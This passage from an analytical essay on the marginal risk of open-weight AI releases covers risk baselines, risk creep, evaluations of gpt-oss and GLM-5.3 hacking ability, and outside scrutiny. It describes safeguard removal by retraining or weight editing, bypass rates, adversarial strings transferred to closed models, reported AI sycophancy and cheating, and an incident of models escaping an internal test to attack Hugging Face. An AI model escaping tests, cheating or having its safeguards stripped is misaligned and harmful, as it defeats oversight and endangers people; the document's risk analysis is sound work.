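| Today's closed models, with their safeguards | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Today's closed models and other open models | 1.45 | 0.05 |

The model adds ten times as much risk when compared with the world before AI as when compared with everything available today. A developer could truthfully report either figure. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' frameworks, calls the two extremes "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines and finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. Meta's 2026 framework mixes the two, using one baseline for "net new" outcomes and another for uplift.

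Strictly, only the last row gives the marginal risk of this release, because the world without it still contains every other model. If no comparable open model existed, the third row would give the marginal risk. The first two rows show how much the total risk has changed, which a developer has to know to compare that total with a tolerable level.

Comparing a model with other open models is relatively easy, because anyone can download and test them. In one such comparison in August 2025, leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But models that match on one test may not be equally useful to attackers. One that runs on much cheaper hardware could still add a lot of risk.

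Closed models are a harder baseline because their effect depends on their safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer, since people do get around the safeguards on hosted models. But a bypass that worked once isn't equivalent to published weights, because the host can still close it and using it takes some skill. The right baseline is the help that attackers actually get from the closed model, which is probably more than none but less than published weights would give, and is hard for a competitor to measure.

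If a rival is likely to publish an equivalent open model in six months, withholding this one prevents roughly six months of added harm. With the closed models in the table as the baseline, that means preventing 0.15 expected successes, compared with 0.3 over a full year. A delay prevents less harm than a permanent reduction would, but defenders could use the time to patch software or improve screening. "Someone else will release it anyway" is therefore a reason to value restraint less, by an amount that depends on how soon the other release is likely.

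A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish how much harm a model could cause after release, when others may fine-tune it further. They want developers to test again whenever they materially change a model's training, tools or release method, rather than rely on the earlier assessment.

### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two baselines against which a developer can measure a model's risk. Under a static standard, the developer uses a particular date, such as 2023, and never adjusts the threshold. This is consistent and gives outsiders a clear benchmark. Under a marginal assessment, the developer considers what its model adds to what is already possible, so the baseline moves with every release. The Forum worries that a moving baseline allows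 "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot.

Suppose that ten models come out one after another, and each raises the risk by 5% of its level at the time. A developer that allows any increase below 10% over the current level would approve all ten, and the risk would end up about 63% above its original level (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A fixed cap of 20% above the original level would stop the fourth release, which would bring the total increase from about 16% to about 22%.

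A forum post called *marginal risk is bs* adds that developers can evade a limit on each release by taking smaller steps. One model that raised the risk by 22% would fail the 10% test, but a developer could raise it by the same amount with four releases that each add 5%. The post also observes that the risk rises faster with more developers. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the risk rises by about 10% a month, though each can describe its own contribution as tiny.

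Open weights make baseline creep harder to reverse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. It objects especially to judging an open release against the developer's previous open release. A company can lower the baseline again by withdrawing a closed model, but published weights stay in the baseline permanently.

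Risk does not have to creep upward. The 5% figure applies only if each model gives attackers something new. Ten nearly identical models might add 5% in total, because an attacker who already has one gains little from the other nine. Defenses can also improve between releases, and if they cut the risk by 5% after each one, it ends up about 2% below where it started. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether risk is rising, and they can't do that by comparing each release only with the latest model. A test too coarse to detect a 5% increase would find no added risk in any of the ten releases, but it would be much more likely to detect the 63% increase if it compared the last release with the original baseline.

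### Developers as one another's baseline

Companies often set the baseline by looking at their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with a published safety framework did this explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

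Their provisions varied in strictness. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It also had to judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's provision was similar and included a promise to press the US government for regulation. Microsoft said only that it considered the uplift a model provides over currently available tools, including open-weight models.

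Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they doubt that companies can use it this way without raising total risk. A company would have to know how capable the competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are, but companies struggle to assess even their own models. For misuse to stay the same, attackers would have to already know about the competitor's model and be able to switch to it easily. They would also have to gain nothing from using the two models together, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because different models have different strengths.

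These conditions matter for open releases too. If an obscure laboratory has already published a dangerous model, an equivalent one from a famous company may still alert people to the capability who had never heard of the first. It may also be better documented and easier to run. The claim that comparable capability is already available can therefore be true but misleading, because some people who might misuse it may not know about the earlier model or be able to run it.

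Williams and colleagues also describe a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the baseline and everyone else moves toward it. OpenAI tried to prevent this by promising to stay more protective than the competitor it was responding to. An open-weight developer can't easily make that promise, because its safeguards may not last long after release.

An open release can also change what closed companies do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed for weaker security on a model if its capabilities weren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. If competitors respond to a release by relaxing their own protections, the release has also caused the extra risk that results, which a laboratory comparison of two models won't include.

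The idea that developers are responsible only for the risk they add has a deeper problem when several developers act alike. Williams and colleagues describe a man who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. If none of the mines' operators protected him, each operator can say that he would have become ill even if it had taken precautions. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

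A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gave a numerical version of the argument for AI systems that escape human control. The commenter imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a system capable of killing everyone and only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first system built determines whether catastrophe occurs. The chance of catastrophe is about 89% with three developers and 86% with two, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The commenter meant to correct the post's estimate of a single developer's share of the risk, which was too crude. But since the three developers are identical, each can claim to add less than 3 points, and by that measure none is accountable for most of the 89%.

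A defender can reply that blame is irrelevant because a framework has to guide decisions, and one mine's precautions wouldn't have saved the worker. That reasoning is correct for a single developer that can't influence the others. It is a poor guide to the rule all developers should follow, because the worker would have stayed healthy if every mine had taken precautions. The marginal-risk argument therefore works much better as an excuse for a particular release than as a justification for an industry-wide threshold.

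### The defenders' replies

Defenders can argue that restraint by one company achieves little. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. This argument is very strong when an equivalent open model is already out, because holding back a second one mostly hurts the developer and its users. It is much weaker for a developer that would be the first to publish a capability, since its release would set the baseline that others later cite. *Beyond the Binary* also treats the lack of common standards as the problem to fix. An open-weight developer that agreed could copy part of Anthropic's provision by saying publicly when it thinks the total risk is too high, even if its own release adds little.

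They can also say that static baselines penalize careful developers. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point, and adds that companies may be unable to sustain a static standard without industry-wide rules. In the example with ten releases, suppose a careless company ignores the cap and publishes the fourth model. A careful company with an equivalent model would now fail the test, although its release would add almost no risk. Holding it back does seem unfair, and it wouldn't make anyone safer.

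But an exception to the cap would be enough to fix the unfairness. A developer could allow limited increases in risk while the total is below the cap, and above it release only models that add no measurable risk to what is already available. The careful company could then release its equivalent model, while the fifth model in the series would still have to wait. The developer would need the fixed baseline to measure the total and the current baseline to measure what a release would add. It would also need tests sensitive enough to detect small increases, or risk would keep creeping up above the cap.

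The last reply is that companies can reset a fixed baseline from time to time. The Forum expects periodic reviews of thresholds to account for changes in the wider risk and in how much risk society will tolerate. This is reasonable when defenses have improved or when a public process has decided to accept more risk. But if companies reset the baseline only because the risk has gone up, the risk still creeps upward, just more slowly. With a 20% cap, three releases fit into each period. After three periods, with resets between them, the total risk would be about 55% above its original level without any developer having broken the rule.

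### What the developer would have to publish

The argument does support a threshold set relative to the models and tools already available. If attackers already have a capability in a form they can use, a developer can reasonably decide that the capability is not a reason to withhold a model. A developer that relies on this argument should publish its comparison: which models and tools it used as the baseline, whether their safeguards were intact, how the new model performed with its own safeguards removed, and how small an increase the test could have detected. It should also report the change since a fixed date, so that readers can see whether small increases have added up to a large one.

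Published comparisons of this kind are rare. Tse and colleagues write that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the additional risk of open models over closed ones as unclear. A developer that hasn't made the comparison doesn't know whether its model adds little risk, so it can't use marginal risk to defend a high threshold or an undefined one. But the uncertainty doesn't show that any particular release is dangerous.

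## Measurements of the risk that open models add

OpenAI made an unusually thorough comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, then compared it with models that were already available. Tests in 2026 of stronger open models, most of them made by the Chinese developer Z.ai, have been less reassuring, at least for hacking.

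### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers had usually assessed open releases by checking how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an open model but not build a comparable one from scratch. They then took that role themselves, using OpenAI's training methods to remove an open-weight model's refusals and to train it further in biology (with a web browser) and in hacking.

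They compared the modified model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get by working around o3's safeguards.

| Tests | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
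| Biology, tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

The extra training helped a lot in biology, though the model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The training barely helped with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many tries, but doing so on a live system would probably expose the attack.

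OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could modify the model to reach High capability under OpenAI's own framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help toward a known biological threat, beyond what they would have had anyway. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss was too. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

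The first answer matters more, because a developer can release a model that stays below the danger threshold even in its worst form, whatever other models are available. OpenAI therefore didn't have to decide whether to release a dangerous model when others are about as dangerous, which is the question that divides people over light frameworks. It was close to facing that question in biology, since it had treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability the month before.

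Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already get from those, which makes the added risk look too large. Other limits of the study make it look too small. Attackers may get much less from the hosted o3 than from a version without refusals, and a team with more data or better tools might have got more out of gpt-oss. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and no novices took part.

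OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it was testing a model that it wanted to release. SecureBio's tests are a partial check on this, although OpenAI ran them in partnership with SecureBio. Wallace and colleagues call their own results noisy and warn about risk creep over a series of open releases.

### How far behind open models are

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that doesn't sell models, published an estimate of how long open models take to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

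AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking cryptography. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

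In the second, the model had to carry out a whole 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or just loses track of a long plan. The networks had no human defenders, so a model that succeeds on them wouldn't necessarily succeed against a well-protected company.

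Others have made similar estimates. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which also makes the lag four months. This is a useful check on AISI's estimate, though CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag in hacking ability for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

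AISI also found that GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15 on tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An open model that only matches an older closed one can still add risk, because attackers can make many more attempts for the same money.

Comparing open and closed models by average score can hide the most important result. CAISI gave Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 had scored 21%. But models earn points on this test for partial progress. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in a joint American and British evaluation, Kimi K3 never achieved the worst outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off,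 so in July they still had a large lead in the most dangerous part of the test.

### GLM-5.3

The lead shrank within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and later published the weights. On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests of the model, in which it compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that it had restricted to selected organizations in April because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the main results:

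| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full takeover of a program's execution, 100 tasks in open-source software | 4% | 6% |

These differences are too small to show that either model is better. If the 410 attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of six. But both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero on the second test, so 4% is a real change. In a separate trial, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

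Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells closed models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors caution about open ones. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) contrasts his view with that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, and notes that both sides have a lot of money at stake.

However, other testers largely support Anthropic's claims about what the model can do. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 multistage attack scenarios, based partly on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Epoch AI tested it on Firefox security fixes that were public in the source code but hadn't yet reached users. Epoch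 AI's *Open-weight models* says GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Barry's estimate is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, because six or seven months before GLM-5.3's launch was early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits and less good at the other skills in Epoch AI's index. "Near Mythos" would then fairly describe its exploit test results but overstate its overall hacking ability.

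Some tests of this type can overstate how well a model would find flaws in unfamiliar software, because the model may remember the test code from training. When Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, remembered code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen the same thing in closed models, so the comparison between open and closed models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. Memory also can't explain the discovery of previously unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's trial.

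### Safeguards on open and closed models

Anthropic also claimed that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they accept that defenders can use it too.

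SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored safety frameworks, had found a similar contrast with GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI doesn't sell models, but it campaigns for stricter risk management, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that the industry shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities.

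GLM-5.2 has safeguards, but an attacker can avoid many of them by leaving out the motive. CAISI sent it 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of CAISI's requests to build exploits as a technical task with no stated bad intent. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

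Z.ai didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about GLM-5.2. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it promised to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards before it published the weights, and to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Anthropic's results suggest that strengthening the safeguards didn't achieve much.

Even much better refusals might not have lasted. Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss's refusal rate to nearly 0% without lowering its scores on general science questions. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's protections costs about $1,200, a small sum for a criminal group. For this reason, CAISI treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

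Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to last better than safety training added later, because fine-tuning can remove a refusal much more easily than it can teach a subject from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times what models with safety training added later could withstand. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so filtering protects less against an attacker who can find the right documents.

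OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous biology text and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology datasets had not been halved. After being trained not to refuse, the two models did about equally well in biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn most of a subject from half of the material. But it means outsiders learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data unless the developer also reports how much it removed and what the model could do after retraining.

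Filtering probably helps less with hacking. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, the cause was usually a general weakness, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early. Developers want to fix those weaknesses for ordinary users, and fixing them will also make the model better at hacking.

### Why both sides cite the short lag

Supporters of open release can argue that restrictions are fairly pointless if open models lag closed ones by only a few months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws this conclusion about Mythos Preview. The argument is stronger if attackers can use closed models freely, because they will have had the ability for months when the open version arrives and will soon move on to something better. In that case, the open release adds only a small risk for a short time.

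AISI draws nearly the opposite lesson. It treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. If the safeguards on closed models work, most attackers get the ability when an open model that has it is released, so a shorter lag leaves more targets unprotected.

Suppose attackers would cause 10 additional break-ins a month if they all had a certain hacking ability, and defenders remove a tenth of these opportunities each month during the lag. The table shows how many break-ins an open release would add in its first month. All of these numbers are invented.

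| Attackers who can already get the ability from closed models | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The estimate varies by a factor of nine with the strength of the closed models' safeguards and by a factor of two with the length of the lag. AISI measured the lag carefully, but the evidence on safeguards is much less complete. Fasano and colleagues' simple attacks failed against Claude, but The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker will choose the easiest closed model that is good enough for the job, so the safeguards that matter are those of the most weakly protected closed model that can do what GLM-5.3 can.

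For a developer deciding whether to withhold a model, how soon another open model will match it matters more than how far it lags behind closed models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and Moonshot AI had announced that it would release the weights of Kimi K3, which CAISI found better at hacking, at the end of July. Withholding GLM-5.2 would have delayed that level of hacking ability in open models by about six weeks, so the marginal-risk argument works quite well for that release. It works less well for GLM-5.3, which Barry still ranked first among open models in October. Withholding it would have given defenders more time while they were still working through the flaws that Mythos-class models had found.

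### From capability to harm

All these tests measure what a model can do, but the marginal-risk argument is about harm that would not otherwise occur. Estimating that harm also requires knowing how many attackers would use the model, what they would have used instead, how often they would succeed against real defenses, and how much the model helps defenders.

In biology, controlled uplift studies with human participants get closer to this, but the main ones leave out the comparison that matters most for open release. In 2024, Meta tested its open-weight Llama 3 by having pairs of people spend six hours planning a fictional biological or chemical attack. Those with the model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether the leading models of the time helped 153 novices with laboratory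 work. Among those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

These results are a good reason not to treat a model's high score on a biology test as a measure of danger. They are weaker evidence about current open models, which are much more capable than Llama 3. The control group in both studies had no AI, so neither study measured what an open model adds to the closed models people can already use. Measuring that would require a trial in which one group had a retrained open model and another had closed models with their normal safeguards.

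Hacking leaves more evidence, and so far that evidence favors supporters of open release. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that AI has so far favored defenders, although he also expects governments to turn open models like GLM into very powerful cyberweapons.

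A quiet month is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model added risk. An attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with Z.ai, and victims often can't tell which tools an intruder used. Serious attacks can also take months to prepare and longer to discover. If GLM-5.3 had moderately increased break-ins by October, the public record would probably have looked much the same.

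## Outside scrutiny and security research in practice

The lack of monitoring that helps attackers hide also lets researchers run tests that a developer wouldn't choose or might not allow. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, many researchers, policymakers and companies are starting to treat openness as a benefit to safety. One argument for this view is that outsiders who hold the weights can check the developer's work. Another, fairly separate argument is that people who defend computer systems can use a model that nobody else controls.

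### What weights allow that an interface doesn't

Someone who reaches a model through an interface can prompt it, which means sending it text and reading its answers. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviews about 550 papers that mention open models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral to find out what else researchers do when they have the weights. In 258 of those papers, researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. Of the eight kinds of use that Miller and colleagues identified, five are impossible without weights, two mostly require them, and only prompting doesn't. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing but prompt.

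Several uses that need weights, such as compressing a model or measuring its speed on different chips, have nothing to do with checking a developer. Scrutiny depends more on retraining a model and examining its internals, the two uses that mostly require weights. Closed developers could offer both through an interface, but Miller and colleagues found that these developers offer very limited versions, partly to protect their intellectual property. So researchers need open weights for this work because of current company policies, and a change in those policies could reduce the need.

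A researcher can examine a model's internals by recording the numbers the model computes at each stage of processing a text. The researcher might compare the numbers for requests the model refuses with those for requests it answers, find a consistent difference, and remove it to see whether the refusals stop. If they do, the researcher has found a cause of the refusals, whereas prompting only shows how often they happen. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people altered a model's weights directly so that it no longer refused any request. This work showed outsiders how brittle the safeguards were, but also gave attackers a way to remove them.

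*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalog of findings about AI models, suggests that this kind of evidence comes mostly from open models. It contains 1,026 findings that a language model extracted from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Most were correlations, measured without changing anything inside the model. Most of the findings that came from direct observation or from intervening in a model concerned open models. The catalog doesn't assess whether the findings are correct, and it covers only papers that an automatic screen ranked as relevant.

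Weights also let researchers repeat an experiment exactly. When a company retires a hosted model, nobody can replicate results that depend on that version. A downloaded file doesn't change, so a second team can run the same attack on the same model years later. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends reproducible tests on fixed versions of open models for this reason. Researchers who reach a model only through an interface can also be unsure what they are testing. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that left OpenAI's InstructGPT out of a comparison with GPT-3 because it couldn't tell whether the two came from the same base model.

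But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reproduce a model's training without its data and code, which most open-weight developers keep private. With only the weights, an outsider can measure a model's knowledge of viruses but can't directly check whether the developer filtered its training data as it claimed.

Perhaps the biggest advantage of open weights is that outsiders don't need the developer's permission. Claude Opus 4.7's refusals stopped SaferAI from finishing its hacking test. A safeguard should produce such refusals when a stranger asks for an exploit, but they also left SaferAI unable to measure the model's hacking ability. With an open model, any outsider with enough computing power can remove the refusals first and run the kind of worst-case assessment that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for.

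Outside scrutiny can partly make up for a developer that tests too little. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Outsiders could run the missing tests, but by then people had already downloaded the models.

### What outsiders have found, and what changed

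The best-known case is R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek published in January 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits the release with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, including work by Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. Outsiders had previously worked mostly on much smaller models. Most models in Miller and colleagues' sample, which ends in 2024, have 7 to 70 billion parameters and can run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. The models most likely to cross a risk threshold are much larger, and few academic groups have the hardware to retrain them. Open weights therefore bring less scrutiny to dangerous models than the number of papers about open models suggests.

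Outsiders have also used open models to find flaws in closed ones. In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to automatically generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. Seger and colleagues report that the same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Without open weights, this weakness would have been harder to find and to exploit.

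The most comprehensive count of papers covers far more than safety research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and identified about 157,000 that used language models as research tools or studied them. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87% included at least one open-weight family. These figures don't show how many papers depended on open weights, because a researcher who only prompts Qwen counts the same as one who studies its internals. Miller and colleagues' 258 papers did depend on weights, but they come from a sample selected for using open models. Neither study counts safety papers separately, so the share of safety research that would be impossible without open weights remains unknown.

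Dunivin's results weaken one argument for leniency toward Meta, that withholding a model would hurt research. Llama appeared in 59% of the papers with several model families in 2024 and in 41% in 2026, while Alibaba's Qwen rose to 62%. If Meta withheld a model, many researchers could use Qwen or another open family instead, so research would lose less than it would have in 2024. Research that needs the new model itself, such as checking Meta's claims about it, would still suffer.

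It is harder to show that outside findings change what developers do. The clearest case involves a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, outside evaluation of the April 2025 update found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The evaluators didn't need the model's weights, and their findings helped users quickly because OpenAI controlled every copy.

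The nearest case for an open-weight developer is Z.ai, which promised after the outside tests of GLM-5.2 to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards before publishing the weights. The tests may have contributed to that promise, but Z.ai could also have made it for commercial or political reasons. The new safeguards were still easy to get past, so outside criticism of GLM-5.2 didn't prevent the same weakness in GLM-5.3.

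The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that closed developers frequently adopt safety techniques first developed on open models. This is a benefit of open research, but only weak evidence that scrutiny restrains the developer that published the weights.

### Model flaws and software bugs

Supporters of open weights often appeal to the history of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. Many people look for bugs, someone writes a fix, and the fix goes into the next version for everyone. Seger and colleagues agree that this has worked well for software, but doubt that it works as well for highly capable models. They use an analysis by Shevlane and Dafoe, who asked when publishing something helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends on five things:

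- how likely each side is to get the knowledge without publication
- how well each side can understand and use it
- how many additional people will work on defenses
- whether good fixes exist
- how easily those fixes reach everyone who needs them

Software does well on most of these. Attackers can often find a bug on their own, so publishing it helps them little. A patch usually fixes the bug completely and can reach users through an automatic update. A flaw in a model is harder to fix because researchers often can't tell which part causes it, and more training may make the behavior rarer without removing it. Models also struggle to tell ordinary input from malicious instructions hidden in a document, and a small code edit won't correct that.

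The other problem is getting users to install updates. Users neglect ordinary software updates too, but they usually have a reason to install them, because a security patch protects the person who installs it. A safety update to a model often protects other people by removing an ability the user may want to keep, and an attacker has no reason to install it. Tse and colleagues add that when many applications use the same open model, an unfixed flaw can make them all fail together.

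Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and concede that openness is especially useful for investigating complex safety problems. Nobody can list all of a model's behaviors in advance, and some appear only after other people have retrained it, so it helps to have many different people experimenting. The software comparison is therefore much better evidence that outsiders will find problems than that anyone will fix them. The timing of the search is very important for a release decision, because if outsiders find a serious flaw before publication, the developer can correct it in the only copy or keep the weights private.

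### Structured access

Seger and colleagues' main alternative is structured access. A developer can let selected researchers download the weights under contract, or build a research interface that lets them retrain the model and read its internal states. It can also pay outsiders to report flaws, or release a model in stages and watch how people use it. The options differ in what they let an outsider do:

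| What an outsider wants to do | Ordinary interface | Structured access | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt the model | Yes, within the safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain it to look for its worst behavior | Very limited | If the developer agrees | Yes |
| Read and change its internal states | Very limited | If the developer agrees | Yes |
| Repeat the test years later | While the developer keeps that version | While access lasts | Yes |
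| Test it before public release | No | Yes | No |

Structured access has already produced useful scrutiny. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before OpenAI released it. OpenAI later invited two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine a July 2026 incident in which its models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. ChinaTalk reports that the groups published their investigation on August 26. One of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a policy of opening the weights of finished models would not have let outsiders examine it. Scrutiny of what happens inside a company therefore requires access that only the company or a regulator can arrange.

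Giving the public access to a model through an interface doesn't always uncover many new safety problems. In an early trial, OpenAI offered prizes for reports of safety problems in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but it said they contained few problems its own testers hadn't noticed. Outsiders might have found more with deeper access, and OpenAI itself judged how much of what they reported was new.

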